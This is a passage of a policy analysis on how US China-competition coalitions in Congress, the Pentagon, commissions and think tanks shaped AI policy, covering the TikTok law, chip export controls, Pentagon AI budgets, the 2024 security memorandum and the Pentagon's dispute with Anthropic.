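Congress has used the act to make technology policy for decades, including to fund SEMATECH, restrict Huawei and rewrite export-control law in 2018. It also used the act to create the Commission. A typical small addition is a reporting requirement. Moylan's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, apparently written for the defense bill in June 2026, proposed that the Commerce Secretary report every year on China's advanced AI capabilities to House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, the committees responsible for export controls.

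The defense act can include AI measures that have little to do with China. In the act for fiscal year 2021, Congress included the National AI Initiative Act, a general law on AI research, education and coordination between agencies. Using the defense act helps the China coalition because a measure against a military rival needs less explanation in a defense bill, and the measure's sponsors already know the people who negotiate the text.

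### TikTok: from bill to law in seven weeks

TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users, belonged to ByteDance, a Beijing company. Donald Trump tried to ban it by executive order in 2020, but federal judges blocked him, partly because the emergency-powers law he used protects the exchange of informational materials. The Committee on Foreign Investment then negotiated with TikTok for years about keeping American data in the United States, but they never reached a final agreement.

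Officials feared that Beijing could obtain data about Americans through ByteDance, or could secretly change what the app showed them. American social media companies also collected a great deal of data and used algorithms that nobody outside could inspect. In July 2022 the Energy and Commerce Committee voted 53 to 2 for a privacy bill that would have covered American and foreign companies alike. The House never voted on it. A bill about Chinese ownership did much better:

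- 5 March 2024: Mike Gallagher, then the Republican chairman of the Select Committee, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, introduce the bill.
- 7 March: Energy and Commerce approves it by 50 votes to none, after a classified briefing from security officials.
- 13 March: the House passes it by 352 to 65.
- 20 April: the House passes a revised version by 360 to 58, in a bill that its leaders combine with aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan.
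- 23 April: the Senate passes the combined package by 79 to 18. Joe Biden signs it the next day.
- 17 January 2025: the Supreme Court upholds the law without dissent.

The law made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to distribute or maintain TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it. Users could still legally open the app. The president could apply the law to other large apps controlled by companies from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

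TikTok may have helped the bill advance. On the day of the committee vote, it sent users a message urging them to call Congress, and callers flooded congressional offices, some of them children. Several members took this as proof that the app could mobilise Americans on a foreign company's behalf, although an American platform could have sent the same message.

Nobody outside the classified briefing can judge how much it mattered. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who received a similar briefing later that month, asked the government to declassify the material. In court, the government admitted that it had no information that China had manipulated what TikTok showed Americans. The case against TikTok, like the one against Huawei, rested on what Beijing could make a company do. Some members may have heard stronger evidence in private, but many had reached their view of ByteDance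 long before the briefing.

The Senate was slower. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired its Commerce Committee, doubted that the bill would survive in court and wanted to give ByteDance longer to sell. The revised version gave it about nine months instead of six, with one possible 90-day extension. House leaders then attached the bill to the foreign aid package. Senators never voted on TikTok alone, so the 79 votes in favour reflect support for arming Ukraine and Israel at least as much as support for the ban. The House vote of 13 March is the best evidence of agreement about TikTok itself, with 197 Republicans and 155 Democrats in favour.

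TikTok and a group of its users argued that the law violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court assumed that free speech was at stake but found that Congress had a good enough reason to pass the law because it wanted to keep data on 170 million Americans from a foreign adversary. The justices did not rely on the fear of hidden propaganda, and they stressed that their ruling was narrow. The ruling therefore gives only limited support to a future ban on, for example, a Chinese chatbot that runs on Americans' own computers and sends no data abroad.

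In Baumgartner and Jones's theory, a new image of an issue should move it to a new venue. With TikTok, the image changed more than the venue. Social media had been treated as a question of privacy and children's welfare, but this bill treated it as a question of Chinese control. The Select Committee, which cannot report bills, defined the problem this way, and its leaders wrote the bill. Energy and Commerce kept its jurisdiction and approved the bill.

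### Non-enforcement and the joint venture

Trump had turned against a ban in March 2024, before the House voted. TikTok went offline on the evening of 18 January 2025, hours before the deadline, and came back the next day after Trump promised to delay enforcement. On his first day in office, he told the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days.

The law did not give Trump that power. It allowed one 90-day extension, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced and that binding agreements were in place. Trump made no such certification, but only the attorney general could enforce the law. App stores faced a penalty of $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for 170 million users, so Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their stores for almost a month. They restored it in February, after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not be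 liable.

Trump renewed the delay in April, June and September. On 25 September he declared that a planned deal satisfied the law and allowed another 120 days to complete it. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American operations. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each own 15 per cent. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the law's limit of 20, and other investors hold the rest.

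It is doubtful that this was the sale Congress demanded. The law forbids any operating relationship with the former owner, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos. The joint venture licenses that algorithm from ByteDance, which also kept the American advertising and shopping businesses. The deal's defenders reply that the venture retrains the algorithm on American data and that Oracle guards the data. The law lets the president decide whether a sale qualifies, so opponents have had little chance of overturning his decision.

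The TikTok law is an encouraging precedent for congressional action on AGI, because the coalition produced it in seven weeks by focusing a broad worry about social media on the part that concerned China. But it was an easy case. TikTok's owner was Chinese, and the American companies most affected stood to gain its users, whereas American companies build most of the leading AI models. The vote suggests that Congress can act quickly against Chinese models or chip buyers, but it gives almost no guidance on whether Congress could do so against an American laboratory.

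The aftermath also showed the limits of the 2024 agreement. Trump suspended a law that large majorities had passed and the Supreme Court had upheld, and Congress did not stop him. He still had to arrange a change of ownership, which suggests that the law gave him leverage even while he refused to enforce it. A president has even more freedom with export controls, because licensing is discretionary by design. That helps explain why China hawks have wanted Congress to put limits on chip sales into law, though the TikTok case shows that a law may not be enough.

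The coalition's members later found the TikTok law an awkward subject. NOTUS reported that Republicans released a 19-minute video about the Select Committee's work that never mentioned the law, the committee's main legislative achievement. In January 2026, Ro Khanna replaced Krishnamoorthi as the committee's senior Democrat even though he had opposed forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok, according to The Star's *TikTok-ban critic with ‘economic patriotism’ agenda to lead Democrats* (2026).

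### The Select Committee takes up AI

The Select Committee published its report on DeepSeek in April 2025, three months after the release of R1. It found that the chatbot sent Americans' data to China and shaped its answers to suit the Communist Party, concerns similar to those in the TikTok debate. The committee also concluded that DeepSeek had probably copied abilities from American models and had used restricted Nvidia chips. It recommended more export controls and preparation for the possibility that they would fail, according to CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*. The second recommendation suggests that the committee was not certain export controls would decide the race.

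AGI itself came up at a hearing that June, where Jack Clark of Anthropic was one of the witnesses. Krishnamoorthi said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe, and announced that he was working on an AGI safety bill. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of such a system. Members of both parties thus used the shared-threat framing in a committee named for competition with China. They were evidently free to raise the danger, but the committee had no way to act on it, since a safety rule for American laboratories lay outside its mandate and it could not report a bill anyway.

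Chairman Moolenaar took the hearing in another direction, and two days later he sent the Commerce Department a plan for American leadership in AI. In the House Select Committee on China's *The U.S. Must Win the AI Race* (2025), he described a danger that could become catastrophic but still came from China. He said the threat lay both in China's ability to build frontier AI and in the countries with which it might share the technology, and he compared this to the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

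In October 2025 the committee turned to the machines that make chips, and reported that China had spent $38 billion on products and services from five leading foreign suppliers in 2024. It brought the chips, machines and models together on 16 April 2026 in House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026). The committee's argument was that China depended on foreign technology at every layer of AI and that American rules left much of that technology within reach:

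- **Machines.** The controls covered the most advanced equipment but left gaps below it. China's share of ASML's sales of the next-best type of printing machine rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024.
- **Factories abroad.** TSMC made nearly three million chip components for a Chinese design firm called Sophgo, and they ended up with Huawei.
- **Rented computing.** ByteDance reportedly arranged to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Malaysia.
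- **Models.** Chinese companies used large numbers of accounts to extract abilities from American systems by distillation.

The report's title makes the conduct sound more criminal than the text does. The House Select Committee on China explains that it uses "steal" in a broad strategic sense, and that existing law does not clearly forbid some of what it describes. It recommended six bills, most of them on exports. It also criticised the Trump administration's decision to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 chip, warning that more than 400,000 could reach leading Chinese firms, so the Republican-led committee was still willing to disagree with Trump after TikTok. The report's summary and introduction present leadership in AI as the goal, for the sake of military and economic power, and do not mention AGI.

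Chan (2026), a witness at the hearing that day, told members in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI and wanted to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government. Some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, did talk about AGI. Chan said the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and a race to AGI.

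Chan also disagreed with the committee about how much China depended on foreign technology. The committee had written that without Western equipment, chips and stolen model capabilities China "could not field a competitive AI industry". Chan thought distillation was a serious problem but could improve a model only so far, and he pointed to original Chinese research that American scientists recognised. He expected controls to slow China in the near term but speed up the growth of its own chip industry. Chinese suppliers had 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90 per cent or more before 2023. The committee repeated the American estimate that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, but according to Chan, Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest model in 2026. Huawei may miss that target, but the committee's account of China's dependence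 may soon be out of date.

American laboratories have learned to use the committee too. Mahmood (2026), another witness, described a memo that OpenAI sent to the Select Committee in February 2026, accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling its models. OpenAI had a genuine complaint and also a commercial interest in limiting cheap competitors. Going to the committee allowed it to present the copying as a national security problem, when it might otherwise have looked like a breach of OpenAI's terms of service.

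Within a week of the hearing, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced bills on chip equipment, smuggling and the theft of models, and the White House had issued a memo on "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American AI (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The select committee's influence is hard to measure, and some of the bills had already been in Congress for months. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, which the April report had identified as one of the gaps. Moolenaar welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

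In December the committee joined Foreign Affairs in questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, under oath for nearly 12 hours behind closed doors. In WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Foreign Affairs, said Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, without saying that they were Nvidia's. Huang maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law. Dan Traficonte, who studies technology competition at Northeastern University, told CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* that a customer might have evaded Nvidia even if the company had done everything in its power. Moolenaar drew a firmer conclusion in a House Select Committee on China statement (2026) the next day, and demanded an export-control law by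 the end of the year.

### Renewal in January 2027

The Select Committee is temporary, and each new Congress must decide whether to renew it. The Washington Times reported in 2024 that the Speaker, Mike Johnson, had signalled that Republicans would renew it, and they did so in 2025. Democrats won at least 250 House seats in November 2026, so the next decision is theirs. They will make it in the rules package that the new House adopts in January, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026).

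The website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網) reports that Meeks wants to bring the committee under Foreign Affairs, which he expects to chair. Khanna and Moolenaar want to keep it as it is, and Moolenaar cites the contest over AI as one reason. Rush Doshi, who worked on China in Biden's White House, and Michael Wessel, a longtime member of the Commission, also want to save it, because other committees see only the parts of China policy within their own jurisdiction. But they want it to focus more on rebuilding American industry and on practical cooperation with Beijing on problems, including AI, that they say neither country can solve alone.

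A merger would not necessarily weaken the coalition. Foreign Affairs can report export-control bills, so the Select Committee's staff would be closer to legislative power, though they would have to compete with other foreign crises for the chairman's time. Keeping the committee under Doshi and Wessel's plan might change more, because a body created for competition with China would then have a reason to study how the two countries could reduce a shared danger. At the end of November, The Rio Times' *Who Will Chair Congress’s Key Committees* (2026) had found no announcement of the new rules' contents. The House is due to adopt the rules when it meets on 3 January 2027.

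## Pentagon and intelligence offices, programs and budgets

The China committees in Congress can investigate and recommend, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies buy and use AI. Because these agencies prepare for conflict with foreign states, they had a reason to treat AI as part of a rivalry well before AGI became a subject in Washington. They also gain staff and money when Congress shares that view. If budgets explain their position, as the theory of bureaucratic politics suggests, they should cite AGI in their budget requests as another reason to grow.

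### Offices for narrower AI

Since 2017 the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, have set up four offices for AI. Congress has ordered a fifth body:

- Project Maven began in April 2017. According to Aviation Today (2020), its purpose was to process video from drones, so that intelligence analysts had less footage to watch.
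- The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, set up in June 2018, was supposed to spread AI through the armed forces and coordinate the projects of the separate services.
- The Chief Digital and AI Office took over the Joint Center's work in 2022. It leads the Pentagon's strategy and policy on data, analytics and AI, according to HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)*, which lists a request of $615.2 million for one of its budget lines in fiscal year 2024.
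- The NSA opened its AI Security Center in September 2023 to help protect American AI systems from foreign attack. Congress has since told it to write guidance on guarding advanced AI against theft or sabotage by other states, as Lawfare explains.
- The Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee is a group, mostly of senior Pentagon officials, that Congress required in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. It is to plan for systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI.

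Only the last of these has AGI in its mandate. The first four date from before or shortly after ChatGPT, and the Pentagon designed the early ones for narrow tasks. Maven started three months before Beijing published its AI plan, and its first assignment was to help the campaign against Islamic State. The Joint Center's first projects included mapping wildfires and predicting when helicopters would need repairs.

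The Pentagon nevertheless justified this work by citing rivals. Its first AI strategy, which it summarised publicly in February 2019, warned that China and Russia were investing in military AI. Later that year Defense Secretary Mark Esper urged technology companies to work with the military and pointed to China's ambitions, according to Transformer. So by 2019 the Pentagon had both the offices and the argument about China, neither of which depended on AGI. When AGI became a concern, these officials already considered a foreign state's progress in AI part of their job.

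### What the budgets count

The Pentagon's AI budget is hard to follow. In 2020 Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, devoted a whole study to where the money for military AI and autonomy went. Each year's published total depends on what officials decide to call AI, and they have not always decided the same way. The table gives what the Pentagon requested, which is not what Congress approved, for selected fiscal years. (Fiscal year 2027 began in October 2026.)

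| Fiscal year | Request for AI | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $841 million | Includes the Joint Center and Project Maven. Autonomy is a separate item of $1.7 billion |
| 2022 | $874 million | More than 600 AI projects across the department |
| 2023 | No total given | |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | AI within the research and development budget |
| 2027 | $48.9 billion | $46.0 billion for computing infrastructure, $2.4 billion for classified work and $0.5 billion for a set of showcase projects. Drones are a separate item of $53.6 billion |

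The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from the Department of Defense, and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) gives the number of projects behind the 2022 figure. Fox News reported the missing total for 2023, and C4ISRNET (2023) reported the request for 2024. The figure for 2027 is the sum of three items in the *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

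Transformer correctly notes that the Department of Defense's request for AI and machine learning more than doubled between 2021 and 2024. Starting from 2021 makes the growth look larger than starting from 2020, when the department asked for $927 million. The increase also fell well short of the fivefold rise that the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body, recommended in 2021.

More importantly, AGI can explain very little of this growth. The Pentagon published the 2024 request in March 2023, less than four months after the release of ChatGPT, and departments start work on a request long before they publish it. China is a more plausible reason. When the Department of Defense (2021) released the 2022 request, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin spoke of "the pacing challenge from the People's Republic of China". Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Pentagon to spend $874 million on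 artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* (2021) said the AI money was partly meant to deter adversaries like China.

Claims about China's AI spending varied widely. Fox News, reporting on the Pentagon's 2024 request, put Chinese spending on military AI at about $1.6 billion, slightly less than the Pentagon wanted. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the defence supplier Scale AI, warned a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. The two claims may not cover the same kinds of spending.

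The 2027 figure is about 27 times the one for 2024, but that ratio is a poor measure of how much military AI has grown. Most of the 2027 money would pay for computing. The Pentagon has been buying clusters of AI chips piecemeal, and it now wants a shared system that the government largely owns, with regional data centres and smaller units that troops can move in containers. Some of that capacity would go to training models. Totals differ depending on what is counted, and MeriTalk reports $58.5 billion for AI together with joint command and control, which includes the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the 2017 project.

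Drones are even harder to classify. Of the $53.6 billion, $14.4 billion would go to defences against other countries' drones and $13.5 billion to logistics such as leased sites and shipping containers. Only $4.5 billion is for software and related work that lets autonomous systems operate together. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) lists a further $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. Counting all this as AI spending would bring the AI request to well over $100 billion, but much of the money would buy hardware and warehouse space.

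The Pentagon also may not get the money. It asked for both the AI and the drone items as mandatory funding, which Congress would have to approve through reconciliation, a procedure that lets budget bills pass the Senate with a simple majority, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The ordinary spending bill covers little of it. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which runs the drone effort, had $225 million when it started in late 2025, and the Pentagon wants $54.6 billion for it, according to Trimble, in *Debrief*. The House Appropriations Committee gave it $1 billion, which probably matches what the Pentagon requested through the ordinary process.

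The Pentagon mentions neither AGI nor China by name in justifying its three AI items. It says the showcase projects will help it "stay ahead of our adversaries" and the shared infrastructure will end waste. This was the largest AI request it had ever made, so it would have been the best opportunity to use fear of AGI to raise money, had the department wanted to. The classified item may rest on different arguments, but it is only about 5 per cent of the total.

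### The memorandum of October 2024

The Biden administration released a National Security Memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024, as the president's executive order of October 2023 had required. The memorandum gave the security agencies their first detailed orders on the most capable models. It runs to nearly 40 pages and also has a classified part. According to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, it mostly leaves out the older AI behind face recognition and autonomous systems, which had occupied the Pentagon for years. It deals with "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance. The term covers models that existed in 2024, so it is not a synonym for AGI.

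The memorandum's first aim was to keep the American lead in developing AI. It told agencies to use their legal powers to bring in foreign specialists, to speed up permits for data centres and power lines, and to treat the theft of AI technology as a counterintelligence priority. Its second aim was to get frontier models into use, so it ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to revise their rules on hiring and buying. Its third aim was to settle who makes decisions about AI, so it required nearly every national security agency to name a chief AI officer and called for a new group to bring those officers together.

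Through these orders, the White House could tell agencies to coordinate on permits, but Congress, the states and local governments held much of the power over construction and money. CSIS adds that agencies had long known their hiring and purchasing rules were an obstacle but had struggled to change them.

The memorandum refers to competitors and to advantages over them without naming China. CSIS considers China the obvious competitor and reads most of the document as a plan to outcompete it. CSIS also reads it as a fuller explanation of the 2022 chip controls. Some allies had found the original reasons, which concerned China's military and weapons of mass destruction, too narrow for such a large change in trade policy. On CSIS's reading, the memorandum showed them that the United States had acted because frontier AI was strategically important in its own right. Because this interpretation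 relies on a document written two years after the controls, it is better evidence of how officials thought in 2024 than of their motives in 2022.

The memorandum also dealt substantially with safety testing. It made the AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department, the main contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models. An administration official called the memorandum "a formal charter for the AI Safety Institute". Within 180 days, the institute was to seek voluntary pre-release tests of at least two frontier models for abilities that could threaten national security, and to issue guidance for developers. It would also work with the NSA's AI Security Center on classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks.

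Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, justified the testing as a way to stay competitive. He argued that officials who doubted a system's safety would be slow to use it, and that the country could not accept the delay. That argument gave the national security agencies a firm but limited reason to keep safety staff. It supports tests that speed up adoption but offers no reason to hold back a model that works well and is dangerous for everyone.

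A companion framework banned some uses of AI outright, including removing the human from decisions essential to the president's choice to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. It required safeguards for other risky uses, though an agency's chief AI officer could waive them if they would seriously obstruct critical operations. Beijing could also accept the rule on nuclear weapons, and CSIS thinks American officials had probably raised the subject with their Chinese counterparts in Geneva that May.

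### Contracts with the laboratories, and the break with Anthropic

In the summer of 2025 the Chief Digital and AI Office signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop military and administrative uses of their models. The combined ceiling of $800 million was almost as much as the Pentagon's entire AI budget request for 2021, though the contracts did not commit the office to spending the full amount.

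The contract with Anthropic led to a dispute over who decides how the military uses a model. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and held that a supplier should not choose its operations. The talks broke down, and on 27 February 2026 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the government had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries, and the designation required military contractors to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic.

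Hegseth made his formal determination on 3 March under two laws. Anthropic challenged his use of each law separately, which is why two courts could reach opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might keep secret access to its models after delivery, but Lin found that the company had no such access to models in national security systems. She also thought the Pentagon's conduct did not fit its stated fear. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology only days before he called the company a risk, and that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model.

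The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which Congress passed in 2018, the same year as the procurement ban on Huawei. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority did not dispute Lin's conclusion that the law in her case required a hostile motive, but held that the 2018 act did not. The question, it held, was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), two pieces of evidence persuaded the judges. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and the company had complained that a military operation under consideration would violate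 its terms. The Pentagon feared that a refusal mid-operation could cost lives. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 act also required malicious intent.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 18 November the administration urged the court to deny the request, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

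The Pentagon had a reasonable point about reliability, since a commander needs to know beforehand whether a system will do what he asks. But it could have chosen another supplier, roughly as happened in 2018, when Google gave up its part in Project Maven after employee protests. In 2026 the Pentagon went much further and used powers over untrustworthy suppliers against an American laboratory.

Anthropic was also an unlikely target for the China-competition coalition. It supports chip controls, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China could overtake the United States if it builds powerful AI first. But agreement about China did not settle how much say a company should have over its product. Anthropic's warnings about AI even became a liability when a think tank allied with Trump cited its statements about the dangers of frontier models in support of the Pentagon (Foretek,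 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

### Doubts about AGI and work on reliability

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. Transformer, citing The New Yorker, reports that one official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". This is some evidence that agencies did not accept every foreign threat that might bring them money, but it is a single official's judgement, and most of the money would have gone to OpenAI.

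Craig Martell, the first head of the Chief Digital and AI Office, said in May 2023 that generative AI frightened him because it writes so fluently that people believe it even when it is wrong. Around the same time, the heads of the leading laboratories were warning of a different danger, extinction. That August, the Pentagon set up a task force under Martell's office to assess what generative AI could safely do.

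This concern predated ChatGPT. DARPA, which had promoted military AI in the 1980s with warnings about Japan, began a programme in 2017 to make AI systems explain their decisions. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI that included reliability and the ability to switch a system off. Section 1533 of the defense act for 2026 created a team to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, the team must assess major systems by 2028 and disband by 2030. The act contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold find that many aim to speed up adoption, while others require standards for how the Pentagon governs its own use.

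These offices' work on reliability shows that they did more than repeat warnings about a race. An official could do this work without belonging to the shared-threat camp, because armed forces want equipment that works, and a model that reports targets that do not exist is a problem whatever one thinks of China.

### AGI enters the law

In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Pentagon. House and Senate negotiators put the committee into the annual defense bill that December, as described in DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). They changed its name to the vaguer "Artificial Intelligence Futures" but kept AGI in its duties.

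The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The other members include the second-ranking officers of the military services and the officials in charge of buying, research, intelligence and the budget. Hegseth can also add representatives of innovation centres that work with the military, which may include people from companies and universities. The law required him to establish the committee by 1 April 2026.

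Two of the committee's six duties concern adversaries. It must assess whether they are pursuing AGI and prepare defences against their use of it. Another two concern the Pentagon's own conduct, including technical and ethical limits that keep people in charge "to the extent practical" and let them override a system. The remaining duties are to forecast which technologies might lead to AGI and to study how advanced AI would change military operations. The text therefore covers both the threat from adversaries and the need for safeguards, and ARI, an advocacy group that campaigns for safeguards on AI, counts the committee as a success. But the committee can most easily examine the danger that AGI fails or misbehaves when the American military uses it, and its remit does not cover whether anyone should build AGI.

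The committee is weak evidence that agencies took up AGI to enlarge their budgets. A senator proposed the committee, the section authorises no money, and the requirement expires at the end of 2027. The budget explanation fits AI in general better, since the Pentagon did cite rivals while asking for more money. It could still prove right about AGI, because the law also requires the committee to estimate the funding, staff and infrastructure that advanced AI will need. The deputy secretary must send Congress a report with those estimates by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part.

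## Think tanks, commissions, funders and companies

Many of the AI provisions in the defense acts of 2020 and 2021 began as recommendations from a temporary commission, half of whose members came from the technology world. Some of the commission's people and ideas then moved through think tanks, private foundations and the Biden White House.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in August 2018, in the same defense authorization act that restricted Huawei. It began with a budget of $10 million and 22 months to do its work, which C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019) described as probably too little. According to EPIC (2020), a privacy group, the secretaries of defense and commerce and the senior Republicans and Democrats on the armed services, commerce and intelligence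 committees chose its 15 members.

FedScoop's *Alphabet, Microsoft leaders named to National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* reports that Mac Thornberry, the Republican chairman of House Armed Services, picked Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, for the commission, and the committee's senior Democrat picked Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Schmidt became chairman, and the other members included Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle, and Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. The vice chairman, Robert Work, was a former deputy secretary of defense who worked at the Center for a New American Security. The commission met mostly in private until the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued, and a federal judge ruled that it had to release records and open its meetings.

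NSCAI's members unanimously approved their final report and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami (2021). They wrote that the country "must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China", as quoted by The Washington Times (2021). *The Final Report* also called for steps with competitors as well as allies to reduce the risks of autonomous weapons, and for AI that commanders could justifiably trust. The summaries of its 16 chapters do not mention AGI.

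NSCAI wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries in chips. Jake Sullivan said in a September 2022 speech that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough.

NSCAI planned its work around the annual defense bill. In its *First Quarter Recommendations*, it explained that it could not hold its recommendations for the final report, partly because Congress would settle the 2020 authorization and budget bills first. The final report came with draft legislative language, and NSCAI then set aside six months to get its proposals into the next defense act, as Defense Daily reported in *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.

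| NSCAI recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Have the Joint AI Center report to the secretary of defense | The defense act for 2021 had it report to the deputy secretary |
| Set up a senior Pentagon committee on emerging technology | The same act allowed the secretary to create one |
| Plan a national computing resource for AI researchers | The same act created a task force to plan it |
| Give chip factories a 40 per cent tax credit | Congress approved 25 per cent in 2022 |
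| Work with the Netherlands and Japan to keep advanced chip-making machines from China | The Commerce Department restricted American tools in 2022, and both allies followed in 2023 |
| Found an academy to train digital specialists for the government | Congress did not create it |

Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA* reports that Democrat Jim Langevin and Republican Elise Stefanik got nearly a dozen recommendations from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) into the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2022 National Defense Authorization Act. With Honor, a veterans' advocacy group, said the final act included seven NSCAI priorities it had worked on. The act also required the Pentagon to report on its actions and spending on the commission's other recommendations, according to AGORA's *National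 Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*.

An expert at CNAS (2021) called NSCAI successful and welcomed a new commission on biotechnology with similar duties. CNAS employed Work, so it was not a neutral judge, but the record supports the expert's assessment, since few advisory commissions get this much into law. NSCAI had members chosen by the relevant committee leaders, and it gave those leaders finished text at the right point in the year.

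After NSCAI closed in October 2021, Schmidt founded and funded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which continued the commission's work. SCSP's president is Ylli Bajraktari, who had been NSCAI's executive director. According to SCSP's *Ylli Bajraktari*, he had earlier worked for Robert Work at the Pentagon and as chief of staff to H.R. McMaster, Trump's national security adviser. Work and Thornberry joined SCSP's advisers. The courts had required NSCAI to open its meetings and records to the public, but SCSP did not have to do so because it was a private body.

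### Two cases for the same controls

The think tanks that supported chip controls did so for different reasons. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), RAND and CNAS focused on computing power and the security of AI systems. In the CSET paper *AI Chips* (2020), Alexander Mann and Saif Khan, who later joined the Biden administration, argued that advanced AI is affordable only on the newest specialised chips. RAND studied how to protect model weights from theft, and CNAS produced the estimates of chip smuggling.

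The Hudson Institute, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) have put more weight on confronting China. Michael Pillsbury, for years Hudson's best-known China specialist, argued in *The Hundred-Year Marathon* (2015) that Beijing had a long-term plan to replace the United States as the leading power. Heritage's *Winning the New Cold War* (2023) treats technology as one front among many, along with trade, defence and Chinese purchases of farmland, and neither its argument nor Pillsbury's depends on AGI.

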